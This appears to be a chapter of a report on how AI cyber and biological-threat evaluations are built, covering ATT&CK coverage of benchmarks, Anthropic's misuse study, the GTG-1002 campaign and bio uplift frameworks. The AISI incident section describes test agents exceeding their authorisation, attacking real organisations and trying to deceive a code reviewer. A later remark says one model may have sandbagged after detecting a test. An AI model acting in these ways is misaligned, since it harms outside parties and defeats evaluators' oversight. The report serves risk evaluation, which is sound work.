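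The scores describe models from early 2025 or before. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI as of April 2026 put offensive cyber capabilities within reach of far more people than 2025 models had.

Since then, MITRE has said more about its plans than its results. In August 2025, two members of the team told Infosecurity Magazine that they were connecting models to Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating attackers (*MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*). They wanted to measure how well a model performs an action, how it adapts and how visible it is to defenders. They also planned to test more models, add scenarios and share their tools. MITRE (2025) publicised the framework in its newsletter that month, but neither account included new scores.

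### Which tactics other benchmarks address

Missotten and colleagues, from KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy in Belgium, sorted the tasks of six benchmarks by ATT&CK tactic. Three of these are 3CB, NYU-CTF-Bench, which is a large set of CTFs, and AI-Pentest-Benchmark, which concentrates on reconnaissance and breaking in. The other three use networks of connected machines. GoAD (Game of Active Directory) is a deliberately vulnerable Windows network, AutoAttacker uses a small network, and MHBench has ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each.

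The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's tasks that fall under each tactic. It uses the list of 14 tactics from before MITRE split Defense Evasion in two.

| Tactic | MHBench | AutoAttacker | GoAD | 3CB | NYU-CTF-Bench | AI-Pentest-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 47 |
| Resource Development | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial Access | 6 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
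| Execution | 3 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Persistence | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Privilege Escalation | 21 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Defense Evasion | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Credential Access | 7 | 11 | 40 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Discovery | 21 | 6 | 40 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Lateral Movement | 11 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Collection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
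| Exfiltration | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| **Tactics with any tasks** | **10** | **11** | **4** | **13** | **10** | **6** |

These percentages, which Missotten and colleagues call coverage, are shares of a benchmark's tasks, so each column adds up to 100. Adding fifty reconnaissance tasks to AI-Pentest-Benchmark would lower its figures for every other tactic, even though the tests of those tactics would not change. Only the bottom row measures how much of ATT&CK the tests cover.

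3CB covers the most tactics, 13, but has only 15 challenges. A figure of 6% or 7% therefore represents one challenge, and 13% represents two. Persistence has one challenge, so a model's score on that tactic is its result on that challenge.

The bottom row also conflicts with a post introducing *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, in which the developers claim that the benchmark covers at least one technique from each of the 14 tactics. Missotten and colleagues find none for Resource Development. Most likely, the two groups classified one challenge differently. For five of the benchmarks, Missotten and colleagues used information that the developers had published. MHBench's developers had published no labels, so Missotten and colleagues assigned their own from written descriptions of the networks. Small differences between columns may therefore come from who did the labelling.

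The "MITRE" test in Meta's CyberSecEval series sorts requests for help with cyberattacks by ATT&CK category and measures how often a model complies. It therefore mainly tests willingness rather than capability. A model that refuses everything does well however capable it is, and complying counts against a model even if its advice is useless. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) checks more directly how much help models provide, using 100 prompts spread over eight tactics, and doesn't claim to be exhaustive.

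*CritBench* (2026) uses ATT&CK's industrial matrix to label 81 tasks set in the control systems of electrical substations. The easier tasks mostly involve Discovery and Collection, while the Impact and evasion tasks are mostly harder, so scores for different tactics aren't directly comparable.

Some evaluations describe their categories as ATT&CK tactics when ATT&CK doesn't list them. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) maps its tasks to "seven MITRE ATT&CK tactics", among them Web Exploitation, Post-Exploitation and Active Directory Attacks. Only one of the seven, Reconnaissance, is an ATT&CK tactic, though Credential Attacks is close to Credential Access. The categories may be sensible for organising the tests, but readers can't compare figures for them with another benchmark's ATT&CK figures.

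### What the tests leave out

Evaluators often complain that there are many tests of exploiting software flaws and few of social engineering (tricking people), evasion or persistence. Counting tests by tactic can't confirm that there are many exploitation tests, because ATT&CK has no exploitation tactic and lists exploitation under several others, including Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. The format of the tests is better evidence. Missotten and colleagues observe that most benchmarks with practical tasks consist of CTFs or single vulnerable machines. A model has largely finished such a test once it has broken in.

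The clearest gap is in social engineering. Murray and colleagues reviewed 24 cyber benchmarks for scores to use in their risk estimates. They rejected most, often because the tests were multiple-choice or graded by a language model. They kept two, both about technical puzzles or flaws in real code, and they name the lack of social engineering benchmarks as a limitation.

One of the 24, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), does test it. Models attempted targeted phishing, and another language model judged how well they did. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B. But Murray and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of grading, and a language model's opinion of a phishing attempt is weak evidence about whether a person would fall for it. As with DeepMind's challenges, the CTF format probably explains much of the gap in coverage, since deceiving someone doesn't produce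 a flag to score.

A table of tactics doesn't show this gap. ATT&CK lists phishing as one technique under Initial Access and has a related one under Reconnaissance. Five of the six benchmarks above have tasks for each of those tactics, but a reader of the table can't tell whether any of the tasks involve deceiving anyone.

Evasion is the largest category in NYU-CTF-Bench, at 23% of tasks, but a model can solve many tasks with this label without having to avoid detection. A task can earn the label by using a technique that ATT&CK files under evasion, even when no security software is running and nobody is watching. The 23% figure therefore does not necessarily contradict the complaint that evasion is under-tested. DeepMind's challenges are an exception, because some of them run real detectors.

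The same doubt applies to persistence. NYU-CTF-Bench has 11% of its tasks in this category, but Missotten and colleagues suspect that the figure reflects how someone categorised the puzzles more than how well they test keeping a foothold in a company's network. A short test on one machine doesn't show whether a model can keep its access, since nobody restarts the machine, changes the passwords or looks for the intruder.

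They consider the shortage of lateral movement tasks more serious. Two of the six benchmarks have none, and in the others they make up at most 11% of tasks. By one estimate, attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement, but the exact number deserves little trust because it comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online. A better-documented figure also supports the concern. The median intruder in 2024 spent 11 days inside a network before anyone noticed, and few benchmarks test what an intruder does in that time.

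The table shows other gaps that get less attention. Only two of the six benchmarks have any tasks for Command and Control, and only two for Exfiltration.

### Why a percentage can mislead

Security companies quoted ATT&CK coverage long before AI evaluators did, and their experience is a warning. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines three commercial products that watch a company's computers for signs of attack. The products rely largely on rules, each of which describes a suspicious pattern and has one or more ATT&CK labels. If a technique counts as covered when at least one rule has its label, the products covered between 48% and 55% of techniques.

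Much of that coverage came from lower-risk rules, which analysts are less likely to act on. Two of the products rate their rules by risk, and coverage fell to about 25% when Virkud and colleagues counted only the high-risk rules. AI evaluators could do a similar check by counting only practical tasks, not quiz questions. That count would exclude all 46 of OCCULT's TTPs, because they come from multiple-choice questions.

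The percentage also doesn't show how many tests each technique has. One product had 142 rules for a single technique, while roughly one technique in ten had just one rule, yet both count as covered. Having many rules for one technique may be useful, because attackers can carry it out in many ways. If an AI model fails one test, that shows only that it couldn't carry out one version of the technique in one setting.

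Techniques also differ in importance. In a plain count against the current edition, each technique adds 1/227, or 0.44 percentage points, whether attackers use it daily or hardly ever. An evaluator could give each technique a weight instead and add up the weights of those tested:

weighted coverage = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the technique's share of total importance, so the weights add up to 1, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the suite tests the technique and 0 if it doesn't. A plain count gives every technique the same weight, 1/227.

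The hard part is choosing how much weight to give each technique. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* compares models' ability to help with particular techniques with five years of data on how often attackers used them. DeepMind's cost estimates would give different weights. Both reflect what human attackers have done, so neither shows which techniques AI could make newly important. Using many techniques also doesn't necessarily make an attacker dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses records of real misuse to question that link.

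Labellers also disagree about which techniques to assign. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or group of attackers, for which at least two of the products had dedicated rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique label. The products fully agreed on one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

That figure probably overstates the confusion, because two companies may have written rules for different parts of an attacker group's behaviour, in which case their labels should differ. But Virkud and colleagues also found disagreement over the same behaviour. Two products had almost identical rules for suspicious use of one network utility, but one company labelled its rule Command and Control and the other chose Exfiltration. Both labels were defensible, yet an analyst might conclude from one product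 that the attacker was taking control of a machine and from the other that data was leaving it.

A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that such variety may not be a problem and could even be good. That is fair when an analyst uses a label to help explain an alert. Variety is a bigger problem when someone compares label counts, as anyone comparing benchmarks by coverage has to do.

Customers tend to overlook all this. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its clients took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The equivalent mistake with AI would be to conclude that a model is 90% safe because it failed a set of tests covering 90% of techniques. An attacker needs only one route that works, and that route may use a technique from the untested 10% or an untested version of one from the 90%.

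### What coverage counts are good for

Missotten and colleagues call some form of mapping the minimum requirement for comparing benchmarks. They concede that a benchmark can have adequate coverage and still consist of easy or unrealistic tasks, and that a list of labels doesn't show how tasks depend on one another. They would prefer more tests of the tactics that take up most of an attacker's effort to equal coverage of everything.

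The strongest reason to count tasks is that a zero is more informative than a high number. A benchmark with 11% of its tasks under Persistence may or may not test persistence seriously, but one with no such tasks almost certainly doesn't test it, and a good overall score on it shouldn't reassure anyone on that point. Without the table, someone choosing between AI-Pentest-Benchmark and MHBench might not notice that neither has any Persistence tasks, and that using both would leave the gap open.

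Labelling mistakes also do less harm here. If two people disagree about whether 3CB has a task for Resource Development, they can check its 15 challenges. Such disagreements are much harder to trace once the labels have been combined into an overall percentage. A table that gives the edition of ATT&CK, the kind of test and the number of tasks under each technique would let readers check the labels themselves.

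An empty cell can be justified. Virkud and colleagues found 53 techniques that none of the three security products covered, and could suggest a reason for 51 of them. Some, for instance, take place on other organisations' websites, where software on the victim's computers can't detect them. AI evaluators may have equally good reasons for leaving a technique untested. Testing whether a model can rent servers under a false name, or fool a real employee, raises legal and ethical problems that a CTF doesn't. If the table is public, readers can ask evaluators for their reasons, and someone else may find a safer way to run the test.

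## What ATT&CK does not record about AI-run attacks

A set of tests could cover every technique in ATT&CK and still miss a danger that isn't a technique. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believes that AI agents already pose one such danger by linking the steps of an attack with little human help. Its evidence comes from a year of real misuse, which Guru and colleagues at the company sorted by ATT&CK technique in a June 2026 study.

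### A year of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, then the current version.

This gave 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The 482 must include sub-techniques, because even MITRE's current edition has only 305 full techniques in its enterprise and mobile matrices combined. Each observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations, and the median account used 16 different techniques. If Guru and colleagues had counted every repetition, the average number of observations should be much higher than the median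 number of techniques. So an attacker who used a technique on one machine would probably look the same in these data as one who used it on a thousand.

Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation. Two thirds of all the accounts (560) developed malware with it, and 65% disguised files or code to make them harder to detect. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement between machines in a victim's network. But those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker than lateral movement.

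Lateral movement made up 0.7% of the observations. An evaluator who weighted techniques by how often these accounts used them when deciding what to test would nearly ignore the activity that best identified the riskiest accounts. However, Guru and colleagues expect that more attackers will use AI inside victims' networks, and that doing so will then no longer set anyone apart.

### How Anthropic scores risk

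The AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) adds three components: how threatening the attacker seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Security analysts traditionally calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × impact, which is zero if any factor is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks a necessary ingredient fails.

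Guru and colleagues wanted to find the accounts and techniques that most deserve defenders' attention, and multiplication would hide some of them. One of their examples is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces self-spreading code that could attack other computers. The beginner means no harm, so the product would be zero, even though the model has helped to make something dangerous. Another example is a malware developer with no known victim yet.

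Suppose, in an invented example, that the three components have equal weight and each runs from 0 to 1. If an account has 0 for the attacker's threat and 0.9 for each of the other two, multiplying the components gives a score of 0, but averaging them gives 60 out of 100.

Because the score is a sum, it is not a probability of success, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of success, or twice the chance of a score of 30. A dangerous criminal who got little help from Claude and a careless hobbyist who got a lot could also both score 60.

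Anthropic's scoring method also affects how much the finding about lateral movement means. Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities that carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If an account gets extra points for moving through a network, part of the gap between 56.4 and 46.8 comes from the scoring itself. To check for this kind of circularity with technical skill, they removed skill from the score, and the accounts stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing lateral movement in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

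Their evidence on the number of techniques is harder to explain away. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have pointed to a well-resourced group five years ago, but that number was ordinary among these accounts.

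### GTG-1002

The maximum score of 100 went to an espionage group, probably linked to China, that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It received the top score even though, as The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports, only some of the break-ins succeeded.

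AI drove 80–90% of GTG-1002's attack lifecycle, but human operators chose the targets and supervised the main escalations, according to AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that the operators also decided how much data to take.

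GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median number of techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for how it linked the techniques. It had built software around Claude that let the model carry out a step, interpret the result and choose the next step, from reconnaissance to data exfiltration. The researchers call this orchestration, and ATT&CK has no entry for it, according to Anthropic.

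Version 19 of ATT&CK includes a record of the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. In its introduction, MITRE describes agents that carried out operations "with minimal human involvement". The table below it lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, such as scanning a network, looking up accounts and collecting files. A human intruder could have used most of them, so anyone who compares campaigns by their tables alone will miss that AI orchestrated this one.

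The table also contains no technique from the Lateral Movement tactic, although the introduction mentions lateral movement. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for the same campaign, including two ways of moving between machines. The difference may arise because MITRE works mostly from published reports, while Anthropic could consult its own records. Lateral movement is Anthropic's best marker of a high-risk attacker, but MITRE's table does not record it for the attacker with the highest score.

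It is less clear that orchestration explains the score of 100. A state-backed group that broke into government systems would score high for threat and damage even if people had typed every command. To isolate the effect of orchestration, researchers would have to compare attackers who had similar backing and similar victims but gave their models different amounts of freedom. Evaluators need only the narrower claim that counting techniques and tactics can't distinguish this campaign from the work of many medium-risk accounts, and one case is enough to support that.

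### Limits of the data

The 832 accounts all come from one company's users, so, like Google's records of Gemini misuse, they leave out attackers who used other models or escaped notice. Choosing accounts with enough detail probably favoured users who made many requests over those who asked for only one thing, which would raise the typical number of techniques per account.

The study also measures what attackers asked Claude to do, which may be only part of what they did. Someone could have Claude write malware and then move through the victim's network with ordinary tools. The 6.5% figure therefore shows how many attackers got Claude to help them move through networks, rather than how many AI-using attackers do so by any means.

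On the other hand, victims could not have supplied most of this information. *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026), written for the security company Vectra AI, calls the study the "clearest public account so far" of what attackers ask an AI model to do. It also notes that most of this AI use takes place on attackers' own machines, where defenders can't see it. Incident reports, the main source for ATT&CK, would miss much of it.

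The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but they concede that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding serious attackers, or at noticing the serious parts of what an account did, the share would rise even if attackers behaved as before.

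The mix of techniques changed much less than the scores. The median stayed at 16, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts fit Anthropic's interpretation, since attackers use phishing to get into a network and look up accounts once inside. But they are small beside the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. Some of that rise may come from accounts near the cut-off, because a small increase in their scores would move many of them into the medium tier. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a selected set of banned accounts can't show that.

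All 13,873 observations fitted categories in ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because researchers who extract techniques to match them to a list will mostly find things that are on the list. To find missing categories, they would have to start with plain descriptions of what attackers did, allow some to fit no category, and look for patterns among those. Anthropic's argument for a missing category comes mainly from a close look at GTG-1002. Other gaps may have gone unnoticed because no single case was as striking.

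### Speed, targets and defenders

Besides orchestration, a list of techniques leaves out how quickly an attacker used each one and against how many victims. According to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), research released in August found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber activity without replacing the methods that defenders already face. If so, an attacker could triple the number of victims and keep the same ATT&CK profile. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) reports that Google has joined other authorities in warning about a new generation of automated attack tools.

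Evaluators could measure speed and scale without any change to ATT&CK, as Rodriguez and colleagues proposed.

ATT&CK covers part of how attackers choose targets. Its Reconnaissance tactic includes research on possible victims, and MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) names two groups that used language models for this research. One of them, Kimsuky, looked for think tanks, government organisations and experts to approach. The entry covers asking a model for information, but not letting an agent pick a victim and begin the attack.

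Guru and colleagues say that ATT&CK also doesn't capture autonomous target selection. GTG-1002 is not an example of this, because its operators chose the targets themselves. Jones (2026) reports in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* that state-linked and criminal groups are using automation and agents to find new victims, which is some evidence that the practice is developing. CTFs and cyber ranges don't usually test this skill, because the evaluator gives the model its target. A model that is mediocre at breaking in could still do a lot of damage if it were very good at finding organisations with weak defences.

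The outcome of an attack also depends on how defenders react. ATT&CK lists ways to detect and counter techniques, but a technique label doesn't show whether defenders noticed the attacker, what they did, or how the attacker responded. An intruder who works slowly over several weeks can get the same labels as one who sets off alarms within minutes. That difference is becoming more important. Most AI attacks are still noisy, according to TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026), but some Chinese hackers now run slower ones to evade detection.

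Anthropic is particularly worried about agents that change their approach in real time, and this ability is hard to test on a network where no defender responds. Tests on AISI's undefended ranges, for example, could not show whether a model finds another way in after a defender cuts off its access.

### Attacks with no human attacker

ATT&CK's tactics are an attacker's goals, and MITRE links many of the attacks in its catalogue to named groups. In 2026, AI models under test reached real outside systems although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and AISI had another such case.

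AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing its changes. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The circumstances were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond it, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. Of the 19 unsanctioned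 actions it counted, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, mostly in one sustained effort, so the rate of 10 in 122 can't be applied to other settings.

ATT&CK has names for much of what the agent attempted. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees) reproduces the version 20 matrix, which includes both social engineering and software supply chain compromise. But these labels don't record that the attacker was a model trying to finish a test. The people who set the agents a hacking task did not want the outside organisations attacked.

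A threat model that begins with a criminal or a spy will leave out incidents of this kind. Testing whether a model can use a technique also doesn't show whether it would do so against people nobody told it to attack. Anthropic's score adds its components, so an incident with no malicious person would score lower, but still above zero.

### MITRE's additions for AI

MITRE has been adding AI to ATT&CK, mostly as separate techniques. Version 19, released in April 2026, included the entry on querying public AI services. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists another, Generate Content, which covers text, audio, images and video that attackers create, with or without AI, to support their operations. A separate sub-technique covers getting access to AI tools, and MITRE applied it to GTG-1002.

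Rees counts nine additions in version 20, which followed in October. They include direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system harmful instructions or hides them in material the system will read. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that MITRE also added the theft of information through AI agents. According to MITRE, version 20 also includes a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

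None of these entries covers an agent that links the steps of an attack. Guru and colleagues propose "new cross-cutting categories" for agentic behaviour that connects several techniques, and say that Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. The proposal does not appear in the release notes for version 20. Anthropic is also developing its own ways to detect behaviour that doesn't map cleanly onto ATT&CK, such as long sequences of steps that a model carries out without human help.

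### Where orchestration belongs

There is a case for keeping orchestration out of ATT&CK even if it makes attacks more dangerous. A technique is a way of reaching a goal, while orchestration concerns who decides which technique comes next. Human groups also differ in how well they coordinate, and ATT&CK has no entry for coordination skill. Orchestration wouldn't fit among the tactics either, because those are goals. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that when MITRE split Defense Evasion in two, it divided the techniques by the attacker's intent.

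An extra ATT&CK entry might not help defenders much. A login with a stolen password looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a model initiated it. If AI mainly makes familiar methods faster, as the research from August suggests, the list of methods is still sound and analysts can record the sequence elsewhere. Rees recommends using ATT&CK alongside the kill chain for this reason. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also has a tool, Attack Flow, which turns incident evidence into connected flows, according to the center's *Blog Posts*.

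ATT&CK is looser than this argument requires, though. Its entries for Automated Collection and Automated Exfiltration record how attackers do something as well as what they do. It also includes behaviour that victims can't observe, such as querying public AI services. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) states that much of this querying happens where the target organisation can't see it. A flow diagram shows the order of the steps, but readers can't tell from the order alone whether a person or a model chose it.

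A better reason not to add orchestration as a technique is that it comes in degrees, whereas a technique label either applies to an attacker or doesn't. Of the accounts in Anthropic's study, 80% misused Claude Code, which can run commands by itself, so a loose definition of orchestration could apply to most of them and would not help tell attackers apart. A strict definition would need a cut-off for human involvement that analysts could agree on.

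Anthropic's cross-cutting categories could avoid this problem if they recorded amounts. For a real campaign, useful facts would include who chose the targets, how many decisions people made and how long the attack took. The 80–90% figure for GTG-1002 helps, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of commands, hours or stages. Someone who made only three decisions may still have directed the whole attack if those decisions were the important ones.

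Investigators have to reconstruct such details after an attack, often from incomplete records, but evaluators can log every command and human intervention while a model works through a cyber range. They could then report how far the model got without help alongside the techniques it used, even if MITRE never adds an entry for orchestration.

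## Biological threat models as a structure for tests

Biology has no equivalent of ATT&CK, so evaluators ask biosecurity experts to divide an attack into stages and then write tests for each stage. In January 2024 OpenAI published what was then the largest human study built this way, and its five stages have shaped later lists of attack stages.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one research task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Everyone attempted all five tasks in writing. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could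 also use GPT-4.

Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 more than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI saw no sign that GPT-4 saved time, made answers more innovative or made the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant.

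That verdict depends on how OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons, and a few of those will look impressive by luck, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. If it corrected for all 50, it called a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

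With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. It is weak evidence of a small benefit, and OpenAI read it in roughly the same way ("at most a mild uplift"). OpenAI also pointed out that standard significance tests guard against false alarms, while people looking for a danger should worry more about missing it.

The comparison between biologists and students is less reliable because the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The biologists' larger gain may come from the version they used rather than their expertise.

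Dividing the attack into stages let graders use a fixed marking scheme for each task, and it showed where GPT-4 seemed to help. In magnification and formulation, for example, it brought students up to the level of biologists who had only the internet. But OpenAI also gave each task a different biological agent and process, so that no participant would learn a complete route to a weapon. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the five tasks did not build on one another. The study therefore couldn't test whether people make choices that fit together, which matters in a real attack because an early choice limits what can work later. A cyber range does test this for hacking.

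### What later system cards kept and changed

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. In its later cards, OpenAI kept the division into stages but tested the model on long written questions, without human participants. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, record that by August 2025 GPT-5 had saturated these questions at all five stages, scoring too close to the maximum for them to measure further improvement. OpenAI had meanwhile added troubleshooting tests, in which a model has to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure.

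Anthropic relied more on people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the key steps. The institute lists no human trial for the six other developers it compared. (One of them is OpenAI, so its 2024 study evidently didn't count.)

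Anterola and colleagues also give results for Anthropic's trials with written protocols. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio rose to 1.97, just short of the 2.0 that Anthropic set in advance as a warning sign. Graders judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were too small to show whether the rise or the fall was real. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

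In one system card, Anthropic arranges its biological tests mostly by kind of task, with headings such as long-form virology, creative biology and bioinformatics. Readers can't tell from these headings which stage of an attack each test concerns. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a remedy in its sample wording for reports, where the developer first states its threat model, including the attacker's skill and budget, and then names the threat model each test relates to.

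As scores rose, developers began to apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model was dangerous. In the system card *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI says it has no definitive evidence that the model, which can use a browser and other tools, could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applies the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. Anthropic likewise introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with a basic scientific education.

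By 2026 the harder question was how much a model could help experts. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons and judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, though with much less confidence than for earlier models. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's assessment of that model focuses on whether it can replace expert researchers or speed them up. Stages based on what novices find difficult suit this question less well, because an expert can already complete some of them unaided.

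### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Two consultancies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, produced the most detailed published breakdown of a biological attack. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that existing benchmarks consist of scattered questions, so a total score can hide a danger. A model might fail three quarters of the questions but correctly answer a quarter that together explain how to complete one whole task. They also argue that benchmarks ignore differences between attackers, since a state programme might want help with something new while a small group might struggle to produce any weapon. Finally, they criticise benchmarks for concentrating on biology, although an attacker also has to choose a target and avoid discovery.

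The framework has five levels. Categories are the broad parts of an attack, elements are parts of a category, and tasks are the activities an element requires. Queries are questions an attacker might ask while working on a task, and prompts are the exact words an evaluator gives the model. The 2025 paper covers only the first four levels.

Ten biosecurity experts helped draw up the categories and elements, then listed tasks for each element. Ackerman and colleagues asked them to leave out activities common to all terrorism and to choose tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years. The experts marked each task as essential or useful, as technical, operational or both, and as general or specific to certain agents, objectives or routes. They also guessed how much a language model could help with it.

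Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote queries. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the experts had thought AI could help extensively with it. They produced 2,991 queries. The team removed those that were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

| Category | Tasks | Usable queries |
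|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 7 | 91 |
| Agent selection | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 13 | 95 |
| **Total** | **117** | **1,361** |

Acquisition and production account for 40% of the queries. Operational security has 11% of the tasks but only 7% of the queries, probably because the team set aside the many questions about secrecy that apply to any crime. The number of queries for each task also depends on how many people wrote them. Tasks that seemed to suit AI had more writers, so an overall percentage of correct answers would probably give those tasks more weight. The framework is meant to let evaluators avoid this by scoring each task separately.

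Ackerman and colleagues deal less completely with attackers' skill. They included non-experts among the people writing queries so that some queries would resemble a beginner's. But skill isn't among the task labels they describe, so an evaluator who wanted a score for beginners alone would have to work out which queries a beginner would ask. The writers' backgrounds could help with that, if the team recorded who wrote each query.

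Ackerman and colleagues call the result a schema rather than a "chain" because attackers may return to earlier steps or take different routes. The schema so far covers only bacterial weapons. They acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody involved has planned or carried out a biological attack, and that a determined attacker may think of something they did not.

### Where the tests cluster

The schema shows what a broad set of tests could include. Work by Anterola and colleagues helps show what developers test in practice. They extended OpenAI's stages to six and matched seven kinds of test to them. The table counts a test once for every stage it addresses. "Tacit knowledge" is practical know-how that people usually learn by doing.

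| Stage | Main barrier for the attacker | Kinds of test, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | 3 |
| Acquisition | Physical work and screening | 3 |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | 5 |
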